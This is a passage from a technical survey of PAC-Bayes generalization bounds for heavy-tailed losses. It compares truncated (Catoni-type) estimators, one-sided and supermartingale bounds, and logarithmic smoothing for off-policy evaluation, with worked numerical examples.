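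The simulations in the conference version of the paper test T only as an estimator of a single mean. Holland drew 10,000 samples of each size from 10 to 100 from normal and log-normal distributions, and gave the truncated estimators the true second moment or variance. The log-normal data are heavy-tailed in the strict sense, unlike the Gaussian mixtures in Catoni's experiments. At high variance, the truncated average was far more accurate than both the sample mean and the median when the true mean was not much larger than the standard deviation. On normal data this gain must come from pulling the estimate towards zero, which helps only when the true mean is close to zero. Centring on part of the sample made the estimator less sensitive to the location of the mean but somewhat less accurate. Holland did not test the Gibbs posterior and named that comparison as future work.

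### The term nu_n*

Write X(h) = R(h) − T(h) for the amount by which the truncated risk falls short of the risk. The term in Holland's bound is

nu_n* = ∫ exp(sqrt(n) × X) dnu / ∫ exp(X) dnu.

It comes from the way he bounds exponential moments. The variational formula gives, for any multiplier c above 0,

c ∫ X drho ≤ KL(rho, nu) + log ∫ exp(cX) dnu.

To get a rate of 1/sqrt(n), c has to be of order sqrt(n). Holland controls the fluctuations of T with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the truncated losses. That range grows like s, and therefore like sqrt(n), which cancels the benefit of averaging. The inequality therefore gives a useful bound on exp(X) but not on exp(sqrt(n) × X), and the ratio of the two integrals stays in the result.

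Holland concedes that nu_n* may increase with n, which could worsen the convergence rate and, in the worst case, prevent consistency. He sees this as a limitation of the PAC-Bayes framework and cites Devroye and colleagues' result that sub-Gaussian estimators do not exist under a few moment assumptions. Alquier writes in his survey that the term will slow convergence unless the losses are sub-Gaussian, and that he does not know whether the outcome is better or worse than with other truncation methods. The survey also prints the scale as s where Holland has s², which in the example would change s from 66 to 4,343 and almost eliminate the truncation. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) repeats the criticism that Holland's bound has a term that may increase with n.

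The logarithmic envelope shows that these worries are too pessimistic. For a single predictor it gives

E[exp((n/s) × X)] ≤ exp(n × M2/(2s²)),

and at Holland's scale the right side is exactly 1/delta. In the example n/s is 152, which is larger than sqrt(n) = 100. By Jensen's inequality, the expectation of exp(100X) is then at most (1/delta)^(100/152), or about 21. Both multipliers grow like sqrt(n), so the exponent 100/152 is the same for every n, and so is the limit of 21. The same limit applies to the expected numerator of nu_n*, and the denominator is close to 1. So nu_n* does not grow with n, except on rare samples, and nu_n*/sqrt(n) goes to zero. This argument requires M2 ≤ 2L. For larger M2, the fact that losses are non-negative gives a similar constant. The impossibility result is no obstacle, because it concerns estimators that must work without knowing the variance, or at many confidence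 levels, whereas Holland's scale uses both M2 and delta.

The term can still loosen the bound at a fixed sample size, because Holland's argument uses nu_n* − 1 where the variational formula needs only log nu_n*. If T is 0.05 below R for every predictor, nu_n* is about 141 and the term adds 1.40 to Holland's bound. The logarithm would add only 0.05, the size of the shortfall. nu_n* also depends on the unknown risks, so it cannot be computed from the data.

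### Matching the multiplier to the scale

A better bound follows directly from Catoni and Giulini's general PAC-Bayes inequality, which Holland's paper also contains but applies only to the mean of a single variable. We set

f(h, X) = −psi(loss of h at X/s),

which is bounded. The left half of the envelope gives log E[exp(f)] ≤ −R(h)/s + M2/(2s²). Inserting this into the inequality yields

−(1/s) ∫ T drho ≤ −(1/s) ∫ R drho + M2/(2s²) + (KL(rho, nu) + L)/n.

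Multiplying by s and rearranging, we get, with probability at least 1 − delta and for all posteriors rho at once,

∫ R drho ≤ ∫ T drho + M2/(2s) + s(KL(rho, nu) + L)/n.

The bound does not contain nu_n*, because the exponent now multiplies the risk by n/s, the multiplier the envelope was built for. The bound also no longer involves the third moment, it allows negative losses, and changing units multiplies both sides by the same factor.

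The best scale is s = sqrt(n × M2/(2(KL(rho, nu) + L))), which is 19.1 in the example. The added term is then sqrt(2 M2 × (KL(rho, nu) + L)/n), or 0.21. The classical PAC-Bayes bound has the same added term for losses between 0 and 4. In general, the added term for a heavy-tailed loss equals the classical one for a bounded loss with range 2 sqrt(M2).

| Bound | Scale s | Added term |
|---|---|---|
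| Holland's theorem, with nu_n* set to 1 | 65.9 | 0.61 |
| direct bound at Holland's scale | 65.9 | 0.39 |
| direct bound at the best scale | 19.1 | 0.21 |

Holland's scale is too large here because it accounts for delta but not for the KL divergence. When the posterior is far from the prior, the bound has to hold at a much higher effective confidence, which requires more truncation.

The average of m2(h) under the posterior rho can also replace the uniform bound M2, because the proof averages the envelope over rho. If we know a bound on m2(h) for each h, a predictor with a very large m2(h) loosens the result only a little, as long as rho gives it little weight.

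The bound requires us to fix s before seeing the data, but the best s depends on KL(rho, nu), which usually depends on the data. We can instead use a grid of six scales, starting near 47 and halving each time. For any KL divergence from 0 to more than 10,000, at least one of them is within a factor of about sqrt(2) of the best scale. If we apply the bound to each scale with failure probability delta/6, we can pick the best one after seeing the data. In the example, using the grid raises the added term from 0.21 to at most 0.23.

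The sample size n must be fixed in advance too. An insurer that recomputes the bound every week and stops when it looks good enough has no guarantee from it. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, show how to remove this restriction. Their recipe applies to any non-negative process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value (a *supermartingale*). Ville's inequality states that such a process, started at 1, ever reaches 1/delta with probability at most delta, and it takes the place of Markov's inequality. For one predictor, the process

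exp(sum over i ≤ t of (R(h)/s − psi(ℓᵢ(h)/s) − M2/(2s²)))

has this property by the envelope. The direct bound therefore holds at all sample sizes t simultaneously, with t in place of n and no increase in the added term. But s stays fixed, so the term M2/(2s) never shrinks. With s = 19.1, the added term after a million observations is 0.106, whereas a scale chosen for that sample size would give 0.021.

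These bounds average over draws from rho, so the risk of a single drawn predictor may exceed them. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) therefore also studies *single-draw* bounds, which hold with high probability over the sample and the drawn predictor together. To get the single-draw version of the direct bound for h drawn from rho, we replace the two integrals with R(h) and T(h), and the KL divergence with the logarithm of rho's density at h relative to the prior.

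### Excess risk of the truncated Gibbs posterior

The direct bound is smallest for the Gibbs posterior rho̅ with density proportional to exp(−(n/s) × T(h)). In the example, the factor n/s is 522, while the corresponding factor in Holland's posterior is 100. A predictor whose truncated risk is 0.01 lower than another's gets 186 times the other's density under rho̅, compared with 2.7 times under Holland's posterior.

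To compare rho̅ with the best possible posterior, we need to know that T does not overstate the risk of good predictors. Applying the general inequality to +psi gives, again with probability at least 1 − delta and for all rho,

∫ T drho ≤ ∫ R drho + M2/(2s) + s(KL(rho, nu) + L)/n.

The rest follows the proof that Alquier gives for bounded losses. Since rho̅ minimizes ∫ T drho + s × KL(rho, nu)/n, the direct bound for rho̅ is at most the direct bound for any other rho. Replacing ∫ T drho by its upper bound gives, with probability at least 1 − 2 delta and for every rho,

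∫ R drho̅ ≤ ∫ R drho + M2/s + 2s(KL(rho, nu) + L)/n.

With s = 19.1, the two added terms sum to 0.42, if the comparison posterior has a KL divergence of 50.

This can be improved when rho does not depend on the sample, as is the case for the best trade-off between true risk and KL divergence. In the second inequality we may then use rho itself as the prior, so the divergence there is zero. The guarantee becomes

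∫ R drho̅ ≤ ∫ R drho + M2/s + s(KL(rho, nu) + 2L)/n,

which is 0.32 at the same scale and 0.31 at the best scale, s = 26.

To apply this to the best single predictor h*, we need to know how much prior mass lies near it. Alquier's survey uses the condition that the predictors with excess risk at most r have prior probability at least (r/c)^d, where c is a constant and d acts as a dimension. Let rho be the prior restricted to these predictors. Its KL divergence from the prior is at most d × log(c/r), and its average excess risk is at most r. For d = 10, c = 1 and r = 0.01, the divergence is at most 46, and the excess risk of rho̅ is at most 0.31. In general, the rate is sqrt(d × log(n)/n). Audibert and Catoni's posterior, which uses truncated loss differences, achieves the rate d/n for the squared loss.

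The second inequality needs truncation because, with the ordinary average in place of T, a single enormous loss can make it fail for h* and all its neighbours at once. The first inequality also holds with the ordinary average when losses are non-negative.

The truncated posterior is easier to compute than Audibert and Catoni's, because computing its density at h, up to a constant, requires only the n losses of h. But a sampling algorithm may get stuck near one of the false minima that truncation can create.

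### Alquier's earlier logarithm

The published result most similar to the direct bound predates Catoni's estimator. Alquier (2007), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers*, clips the difference between two predictors' losses from above and applies −log(1 − x) to the result. In the simpler case of a single non-negative loss, let Y be the loss clipped at a × s, for some a below 1. Then exp(log(1 − Y/s)) equals 1 − Y/s, so its expectation is exactly 1 − E[Y]/s, and the Chernoff method does not need the inequality it usually requires at this step. Alquier also matches the multiplier of the risk to the clipping level, as in the direct bound.

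This logarithm increases the losses, counting a loss of 0.4s as 0.51s, compared with 0.39s under Catoni's polynomial. The increase replaces the term M2/(2s), so the bound on the clipped risk needs no moment assumption. Bounding the part of the risk above the clipping level still requires an assumption.

Alquier shows by example that this can't be avoided. Suppose one predictor always has zero loss, and another has a loss of c × n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. The second predictor's risk is c, which can be arbitrarily large. But in about 37 percent of samples of size n, all of its losses are zero, and the two predictors look identical. No bound computed from the data alone can therefore be both valid and useful for arbitrary non-negative losses, so M2 has to come from outside the data.

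Alquier introduced the method in his 2006 doctoral thesis. The version in his survey clips at s itself, which makes the transformed loss infinite if any loss reaches s. The factor a prevents this. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues later applied the method to losses with a finite moment of order p. Their rate is 1/sqrt(n) for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows.

### Logarithmic smoothing in off-policy learning

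The same logarithm has become useful in *off-policy evaluation*, where truncation errs on the safe side. For example, an online shop may have a record of which products it showed to which visitors and who clicked, and want to know how a new way of choosing products would have done, without trying it on customers. The rule that collected the data is the *behaviour policy*, and the new rule is the *target policy*. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's expected reward from the old data.

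The standard estimator multiplies each observed reward by an *importance weight*, the probability that the new (target) policy shows the product divided by the probability that the old (behaviour) policy shows it. If the old policy showed a product with probability 0.001 and the new one would show it with probability 0.5, a single click counts as 500 clicks. The weighted average is unbiased as long as the old policy has some chance of showing every product the new one might show. But its variance can be very high, even though each reward is either 0 or 1.

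*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weighted reward z with log(1 + lambda × z)/lambda, with 1/lambda serving as the truncation scale. With lambda = 0.01, a weighted reward of 2 counts as 1.98 and one of 500 counts as 179. The function never becomes flat. For small z it lies below Catoni's envelope, so Catoni's bounds do not apply to it.

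The proof for one policy takes three lines. Let G be the policy's true expected reward. The expectation of 1 + lambda × z is 1 + lambda × G, so the product of (1 + lambda × zᵢ)/(1 + lambda × G) over the n observations has expectation 1. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − delta,

(1/n) × sum over i of log(1 + lambda × zᵢ) ≤ log(1 + lambda × G) + L/n.

Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the true reward G is at least the smoothed estimate minus L/(lambda × n). With n = 10,000, lambda = 0.01 and delta = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.046. (Using the logarithm on the right side as it stands gives a slightly better bound.)

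The shop's guarantee involves no variance, second moment or bound on the weights, because the shop needs a lower bound on rewards. If very large weighted rewards are missing from its sample, the true reward is only higher than the bound. The insurer needs an upper bound on losses, so very large losses missing from the sample make the true risk higher than it looks. Truncating the shop's rewards also lowers the estimate, so the bound does not have to correct for it. Sakhi and colleagues follow the principle of *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy with the best guaranteed reward rather than the best estimated reward.

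To learn a policy from an infinite class, Sakhi and colleagues treat it as a posterior over deterministic rules. The policy shows product a to visitor x with the probability that a rule drawn from the posterior picks a. For a single rule, the importance weight is 1 divided by the behaviour policy's probability of the product shown if the rule picks that product, and 0 otherwise. Averaging the logarithm over the posterior therefore smooths only the behaviour probability and multiplies the result by the target probability. In the example with the weight of 500, this variant counts a click as 120 instead of 179, so it is more pessimistic. Its PAC-Bayes bound replaces L in the earlier bound with KL(rho, nu) + L and also follows from Alquier's method. They usually take the behaviour policy as the prior, so the KL divergence penalizes new policies that differ greatly from the old one.

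Their guarantee for the learned policy resembles the one for the truncated Gibbs posterior. With probability at least 1 − delta, its expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

lambda × S + 2(KL(rho*, nu) + log(2/delta))/(lambda × n),

where rho* is the posterior of the best policy. S is a damped second moment of the best policy's weighted rewards, in which very large values count roughly in proportion to their size and not to its square. It is finite even if the ordinary second moment is not. Only the best policy's weights matter here, so it does no harm if the data say little about bad policies.

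For the experiments, Sakhi and colleagues converted classification data sets into bandit problems, in which the learner sees only whether its chosen label earned a reward. They measured how far each bound lay from the true value, relative to that value:

| Observations | Logarithmic smoothing | Implicit exploration | Clipping with empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.362 | 0.373 | 0.917 |
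| 4,096 | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.327 |
| 16,384 | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.138 |

Logarithmic smoothing gave the tightest bounds across about 500 combinations of data sets and policies. Its bounds were much tighter than those from clipping, but only slightly tighter than those from *implicit exploration*, which adds a constant to the behaviour probability before dividing by it. Sakhi and colleagues prove that the logarithmic smoothing bound is never looser than the implicit exploration bound.

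In 110 tests of choosing among four policies, the pessimistic methods never picked one worse than the behaviour policy, whereas the usual estimators sometimes did. In 200 learning tests, the policy that minimized the new PAC-Bayes bound closed an average of 37 percent of the gap between the behaviour policy and a perfect one, and the bound guaranteed 26 percent. This guarantee was substantially better than those of the competing methods, but the policies produced by implicit exploration performed about as well as those produced by minimizing the new bound.

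The method requires nonnegative rewards. This excludes *doubly robust* estimators, which subtract a predicted reward before weighting and so can produce terms of either sign. Catoni's psi handles both signs, but the bound then needs M2 again.

The bound of Sakhi and colleagues also assumes that all the data arrive in one batch, but a shop would typically deploy the new policy, collect more data with it and learn again. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) uses PAC-Bayes bounds for online learning to extend the analysis to repeated updates, each of which can use all earlier batches. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) analyses a different non-linear estimator for heavy-tailed weighted rewards. The estimator averages exponentials of the weighted rewards, with a negative coefficient in the exponent, and takes the logarithm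 of the average, so one very large reward has almost no influence on the result.

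## PAC-Bayes bounds that keep the ordinary average (2018–2026)

The ordinary average r(h) of the losses is more practical than the truncated risk because it is convex whenever each loss is convex and requires no choice of scale. Several authors have therefore kept r(h) as the quantity to minimize and looked for PAC-Bayes bounds that hold for heavy-tailed losses. The first such bound is extremely loose, but for non-negative losses a one-line inequality gives an upper bound on the risk with the same added term as the truncated bound.

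The running example still has n = 10,000 observations, second moments of at most M2 = 4, KL(rho, nu) = 50 and delta = 0.01, and L is log(1/delta).

### Chebyshev's inequality with a posterior

Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, avoid exponentials altogether. Their general theorem uses Hölder's inequality, which in the finite-variance case becomes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

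∫ |R − r| drho = ∫ |R − r| × (drho/dnu) dnu ≤ sqrt(∫ (R − r)² dnu) × sqrt(∫ (drho/dnu)² dnu).

The first factor does not depend on rho. The integral inside it has expectation v/n, where v is the variance of the loss averaged over the prior, so Markov's inequality keeps it below v/(n × delta) with probability at least 1 − delta. The integral in the second factor equals 1 + chi², where chi² is the *chi-squared divergence* of rho from nu. With probability at least 1 − delta, for all rho at once,

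|∫ R drho − ∫ r drho| ≤ sqrt(v × (1 + chi²)/(n × delta)).

This replaces the logarithm of 1/delta with a power, and it also makes the bound grow much faster as the posterior moves away from the prior. By Jensen's inequality, log(1 + chi²) = log ∫ (drho/dnu) drho is at least KL(rho, nu), so 1 + chi² is at least exp(KL(rho, nu)). At a KL divergence of 50, that is 5 × 10²¹. With v = 4, the right side is then at least 14 billion, compared with 0.21 for the truncated bound, and reducing it to 0.21 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ observations. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, 1 + chi² equals exp(2 KL), which makes the right side about 10²¹. The right side is 0.20 even when the posterior equals the prior.

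Although the proof is crude, no bound that covers errors of the average in both directions can be much smaller under a finite variance alone. With a uniform prior on K predictors and a posterior that picks one of them, 1 + chi² equals K, and the bound is the one given by Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound. Suppose the K losses are independent and follow Catoni's three-point distribution. When Kv/(ns²) is small, it is approximately the probability that at least one average misses its mean by s or more, so an error of sqrt(Kv/(n × delta)) occurs with probability about delta.

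Alquier and Guedj's bound improves when the loss has more finite moments. For sub-Gaussian losses and K predictors, they apply their theorem with a moment of order 2 log(2K/delta) and recover an error of order sqrt(log(K/delta)/n).

For finite variance, the posterior that minimizes their bound has a density proportional to u − r(h) where that is positive and zero elsewhere. Unlike a Gibbs posterior, it gives no mass to predictors with an average loss above u. The value of u solves ∫ (u − r)₊² dnu = v/(n × delta) and is also the guaranteed bound on the risk. In the example, u is 1.28 if half the prior mass has an average loss of 1 and the other half has an average loss of 2.

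In many dimensions the rate becomes very slow. Suppose the predictors whose average loss is within g of the smallest have prior probability at least g^d. Restricting the prior to them gives a risk of at most the smallest average loss plus g + g^(−d/2) × sqrt(v/(n × delta)). For d = 10 the best g makes the added part 1.2 in the example, and it shrinks like n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. (The published exponent is twice as large because the optimization drops a square root.)

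The method handles dependent data well. The proof uses independence only to control the variance of the average, and for a time series that variance is still of order 1/n if distant observations are nearly independent. Alquier and Guedj measure dependence by the *mixing coefficient*, the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| for an event A about one observation and an event B about another a given number of steps later. Their main example is predicting each value of a series from the one before it, under squared loss. The bound requires a finite sixth moment and mixing coefficients whose cube roots have a finite sum. As far as they know, it was the first PAC bound for time series that assumed neither bounded data nor exponential moments. They concede that their rates are often suboptimal.

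### One direction is enough for an upper bound

An upper bound on the risk fails only if the average falls too far below the risk, and for non-negative losses the Chernoff method still bounds the probability of this.

To get an explicit bound, we use exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0. Both sides equal 1 at x = 0, and the slope on the right, x − 1, is never below the slope on the left, −exp(−x). Now put x = loss/s for some s above 0 and take expectations:

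log E[exp(−loss/s)] ≤ −R(h)/s + m2(h)/(2s²).

This is the same estimate that the logarithmic envelope gives for −psi(loss/s), but it contains no psi. We insert f = −loss/s into Catoni and Giulini's general PAC-Bayes inequality. This f has no lower bound, but the proof still works because exp(f) never exceeds 1. Multiplying by s gives, with probability at least 1 − delta and for all rho at once,

∫ R drho ≤ ∫ r drho + M2/(2s) + s(KL(rho, nu) + L)/n.

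The number s is now only a parameter in the proof and no longer truncates the losses. At s = 19.1 the added term is 0.21, the same as for truncated losses. When half the prior mass has an average loss of 1 and the other half has an average loss of 2, the bound is about 1.07, compared with Alquier and Guedj's 1.28.

Heavy tails barely loosen the bound here. For sub-Gaussian losses with variance parameter 4, *More PAC-Bayes bounds* gives a bound with an added term of 0.23 in the same example. The one-sided bound is no larger, even after accounting for the choice of s from the grid of six scales. But the sub-Gaussian bound allows losses of either sign, while the one-sided argument fails for losses with a heavy negative tail, because exp(−x) then has an infinite expectation.

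The bound still needs M2 to limit the risk from huge losses that the sample misses, as in Alquier's example of a rare loss of c × n. As before, the average of m2(h) under rho can replace M2. If each predictor h has a known maximum loss, which may differ between predictors, the square of that maximum bounds m2(h).

### All sample sizes at once

Chugg and colleagues state a stronger form of the one-sided bound, which they believed to be new. It holds at every sample size t simultaneously, and the posterior may change after every observation. The proof uses the supermartingale argument for truncated losses, with ℓᵢ(h)/s in place of psi(ℓᵢ(h)/s).

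As with truncated losses, the term M2/(2s) never shrinks if s is fixed. Chugg and colleagues allow 1/s to change from one observation to the next, as long as each value depends only on earlier data. Call these values lambda₁, lambda₂, and so on. If the risk stays constant over time, then for all t and rho the risk exceeds the average loss weighted by the lambdas by at most

(sum of lambdaᵢ² × M2/2 + KL(rho, nu) + L)/(sum of lambdaᵢ).

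With lambdaᵢ = 1.67/sqrt(i), this is 0.33 after 10,000 observations and 0.040 after a million, compared with 0.21 and 0.106 for the fixed scale of 19.1. The decreasing lambdaᵢ does better at large t, but it produces an odd estimate in which the first observation has a thousand times the weight of the millionth.

The losses need not be independent. If they are dependent, each mean and second moment is conditional on the past, and the bound applies to the average of the conditional risks along the observed history. Alquier and Guedj's bound for time series applies to the unconditional risk instead.

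Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales*, use a supermartingale due to Bercu and Touati that doesn't need non-negative losses. It rests on the inequality

exp(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3,

which holds for every real x. To check it, take the logarithm of the right side minus the exponent on the left. This difference is zero at x = 0, and its slope has the sign of x. With x = (R(h) − loss)/s, which has mean zero, Chugg and colleagues obtain

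∫ R drho ≤ ∫ r drho + (1/(6sn)) × sum over i of ∫ (ℓᵢ − R)² drho + (1/(3s)) ∫ v drho + s(KL(rho, nu) + L)/n,

where v(h) is the variance of the loss of h. In expectation, the two middle terms add up to the average variance divided by 2s, so the second moment no longer matters. The same argument with −x bounds the error in the other direction, and together the two directions cost log(2/delta) instead of log(1/delta).

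A two-sided bound for the ordinary average with a logarithm of 1/delta is consistent with Catoni's lower bound because its right side contains the squared deviations in the sample, which are enormous on exactly those samples where one loss distorts the average. If one of the 10,000 losses is 10,000 and s = 19.1, that loss raises the truncated bound by at most 0.0018, the one-sided bound by 1, and the Haddouche–Guedj bound by 88. Chugg and colleagues call their own bound the looser of the two, since the average of the squared losses converges to its expectation, but on a sample with one huge loss their bound is the tighter one.

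### What truncation still buys

The two upper bounds have the same added term, and for non-negative losses the truncated risk never exceeds the average loss. The truncated bound is therefore at least as good on every sample, though on most samples the difference is small. At s = 19.1, the polynomial psi reduces a loss of 5 by less than 0.06.

The larger benefit concerns excess risk. Suppose the insurer uses the Gibbs posterior with density proportional to exp(−(n/s) × r(h)), which minimizes the one-sided bound. As with the truncated posterior, comparing it with a fixed rho also requires that ∫ r drho not be far above ∫ R drho, which is harder to guarantee when losses are heavy-tailed.

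The damage is smaller than Alquier and Guedj's theorem suggests. Because rho is fixed, ∫ r drho is the average of n independent variables with variance at most M2, and Chebyshev's inequality applies to it without any divergence term. With probability at least 1 − 2 delta,

∫ R drho̅ ≤ ∫ R drho + M2/(2s) + s(KL(rho, nu) + L)/n + sqrt(M2/(n × delta)),

where rho̅ is now the Gibbs posterior built on ordinary averages. If rho has a KL divergence of 50, the added terms sum to 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the truncated Gibbs posterior. At moderate confidence, ordinary averaging is therefore quite competitive. At delta = 10⁻⁶ the truncated guarantee is 0.35 and the ordinary one is about 20, which is worthless because no risk can exceed sqrt(M2) = 2.

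The ordinary Gibbs posterior can actually fail at high confidence. Suppose one predictor always has a loss of 1.9, and a second has a loss of 20,000 with probability 10⁻⁸ and zero otherwise. Their second moments are 3.6 and 4, but the second predictor's risk is only 0.0002. About one in every 10,000 samples of size 10,000 contains a huge loss, which raises the second predictor's average loss to at least 2. With s = 19.1 and equal prior weights, the ordinary Gibbs posterior then puts nearly all its mass on the first predictor, and its excess risk is about 1.9. The truncated posterior still favors the second predictor, whose truncated risk is only 0.0018 when one huge loss appears.

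This example depends on two predictors whose losses can differ by an enormous amount, so it does not arise when loss differences are bounded.

### Clipping inside the proof

One can also truncate in the proof and leave the average alone. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues do this with the method from Alquier's thesis, for non-negative losses whose moment of order p is at most M_p. They split each loss at a level B, which they write as n/lambda. The part up to B is bounded, so a PAC-Bayes bound for bounded losses covers it. The part above B has expectation

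E[(loss − B)₊] = ∫ P(loss > t) dt over t from B upwards ≤ M_p/((p − 1) × B^(p−1)),

by Markov's inequality applied to the p-th power of the loss. Since the clipped average never exceeds the ordinary one, r(h) can stand in the final bound. (Their refined estimate sets losses above B to zero instead. For p above 2, the factor 1/(p − 1) is then too small and should be 1.)

The bounded part contributes a term of order B × KL/n, so a larger B increases this term and reduces the tail term. Balancing the two gives the rate n^(−(p−1)/p). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that a better choice of B prevents the tail term from dominating and slowing the rate, as Alquier's survey had suggested it would. Their bound also covers all B at once, so B can depend on the data.

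Their bound reaches this rate only by multiplying r by gamma × log(gamma/(gamma − 1)), where gamma is a parameter above 1. This factor is always above 1 and comes close to 1 only when gamma is large, but a large gamma also increases the added term. If the average loss stays at some positive level as n grows, the best choice of gamma for p = 2 leaves a gap of order n^(−1/3) between the bound and the average.

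In the example, with an average loss of 1, the best parameters give a risk bound of 1.77, compared with 1.21 from the one-sided inequality. Clipping inside the proof helps when the average loss is close to zero and more moments are finite. If r = 0, p = 4 and M₄ = 16, the bound is about 0.065, well below 0.21.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also derive a bound that uses the variance instead of the second moment, and compare it with Alquier and Guedj's. In one of their settings, n = 10,000, delta = 0.025, the variance is 1, the average loss is 0.025 and chi² is 200, so the KL divergence is at most 5.3. Alquier and Guedj's bound on the risk is then 0.92, and the new one is about 0.17. If the second moment is also close to 1, the one-sided inequality gives a bound of 0.07.

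The theorem assumes a bound on the variance of each predictor's loss, but the proof requires a bound on the variance over both the data and the random draw of the predictor. The assumed bound therefore also has to cover the variation in risk across the posterior, unless the posterior's predictors have similar risks.

### Fewer than two moments

Chugg and colleagues leave open whether a time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound is possible when only a moment of order p below 2 is finite. Supermartingales of Catoni's type exist for such losses, but they don't lead to an explicit formula for the risk. For non-negative losses, a small change to the one-sided inequality answers the question. For 1 < p ≤ 2 and x ≥ 0,

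exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x^p/p.

Both sides again equal 1 at zero. Comparing slopes, we need x^(p−1) ≥ 1 − exp(−x), which is true because x^(p−1) is at least x for x up to 1 and at least 1 afterwards. The rest of the argument is unchanged, including the use of Ville's inequality, and yields

∫ R drho ≤ ∫ r drho + M_p/(p × s^(p−1)) + s(KL(rho, nu) + L)/n.

At the best s for a given sample size, the added term is M_p^(1/p) × (p(KL(rho, nu) + L)/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p). In the example, if M_p^(1/p) is 2 for each p, the term is 0.21 for p = 2, 0.51 for p = 1.5 and 1.55 for p = 1.1. The bound for p = 1.1 is almost uninformative, since the risk can't exceed 2 anyway.

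Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, also obtains the rate n^(−(p−1)/p). The paper sets p = 1 + epsilon, with epsilon between 0 and 1, and proves bounds of order n^(−epsilon/(1+epsilon)) on the difference between the risk and the ordinary average. These include PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds that hold uniformly over a class, and Aminian applies the results to Gibbs posteriors and to training algorithms that add noise at each step. Halving such a bound takes eight times as much data when epsilon = 0.5 and about 2,000 times as much when epsilon = 0.1.

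Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, reach the same rate with a different estimate. The *tilted empirical risk* averages exp(t × loss) over the sample, takes the logarithm and divides by t. With a negative t, large losses lose most of their influence, so this estimate belongs with truncation rather than with the ordinary average. In the sample of 999 losses of 1 and one loss of 10,000, t = −0.05 gives 1.02, the same as Catoni and Giulini's psi at s = 20.

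Outside PAC-Bayes, Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues assume a finite moment of order p in *Stability beyond Bounded Differences* and measure an algorithm's *stability*, meaning how little its output changes when one data point changes. Their concentration inequalities extend McDiarmid's, which requires a fixed limit on how much any single data point can change the result. Light tails are still a common assumption in current PAC-Bayes work. For example, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats bounded losses and extends its results to sub-exponential ones.

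The table compares the upper bounds on the risk. The last column gives the amount each bound adds to an average loss of 1 in the running example, on a sample without unusually large losses.

| Bound | Estimate | Assumption | Growth with 1/delta | Divergence | Rate | Added in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alquier and Guedj | ordinary average | finite variance | square root | chi-squared | n^(−1/2) | over 10¹⁰ |
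| Chugg and colleagues, one-sided | ordinary average | second moment, losses ≥ 0 | sqrt(log) | KL | n^(−1/2) | 0.21 |
| Haddouche and Guedj | ordinary average plus squared deviations | second moment | sqrt(log) | KL | n^(−1/2) | about 0.21 |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | ordinary average times a factor above 1 | moment of order p, losses ≥ 0 | log^((p−1)/p) | KL | n^(−(p−1)/p), apart from the factor | 0.77 (p = 2) |
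| one-sided, 1 < p < 2 | ordinary average | moment of order p, losses ≥ 0 | log^((p−1)/p) | KL | n^(−(p−1)/p) | 0.51 (p = 1.5) |
| truncated bound | truncated risk | second moment | sqrt(log) | KL | n^(−1/2) | 0.21 |

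## Losses with infinite variance and neural networks (2018–2026)

If the insurer's prediction errors have finite moments only up to order 3, their squares have finite moments only up to order 1.5, so the squared loss has infinite variance. Catoni's bounds then give no guarantee, because they contain the second moment of the loss, which is infinite. Since about 2018, several authors have adapted his envelope to losses with a finite moment of order beta, where beta is between 1 and 2.

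### A lower power in the envelope

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Catoni's M-estimator under Finite α-th Moment Assumption*, replace x²/2 with |x|^beta/beta:

−log(1 − x + |x|^beta/beta) ≤ psi(x) ≤ log(1 + x + |x|^beta/beta).

Others use a different constant C in place of 1/beta, so we keep C general. Let M be an upper bound on E|X|^beta. Then

E[exp(psi(X/s))] ≤ 1 + m/s + C × M/s^beta ≤ exp(m/s + C × M/s^beta),

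and the same holds for −psi with the sign of m reversed. Markov's inequality now works as it did for Catoni's averaged estimator T. With probability at least 1 − 2 eps,

|T − m| ≤ C × M/s^(beta−1) + s log(1/eps)/n.

The best scale is s = ((beta − 1) × C × M × n/log(1/eps))^(1/beta), and it gives

|T − m| ≤ K × M^(1/beta) × (log(1/eps)/n)^((beta−1)/beta), where K = (beta/(beta − 1)) × ((beta − 1) × C)^(1/beta).

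For beta = 2 and C = 1/2, K is sqrt(2), as before. For beta = 1.5, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so it is about 0.01 for a million observations, before constants, and reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. With M = 1, eps = 0.01 and Chen and colleagues' constant, the bound for a million observations is 0.024, compared with 0.003 for a variable whose second moment is 1. The scale s is about 1,700 instead of 330, so the variable with the heavier tail is truncated less.

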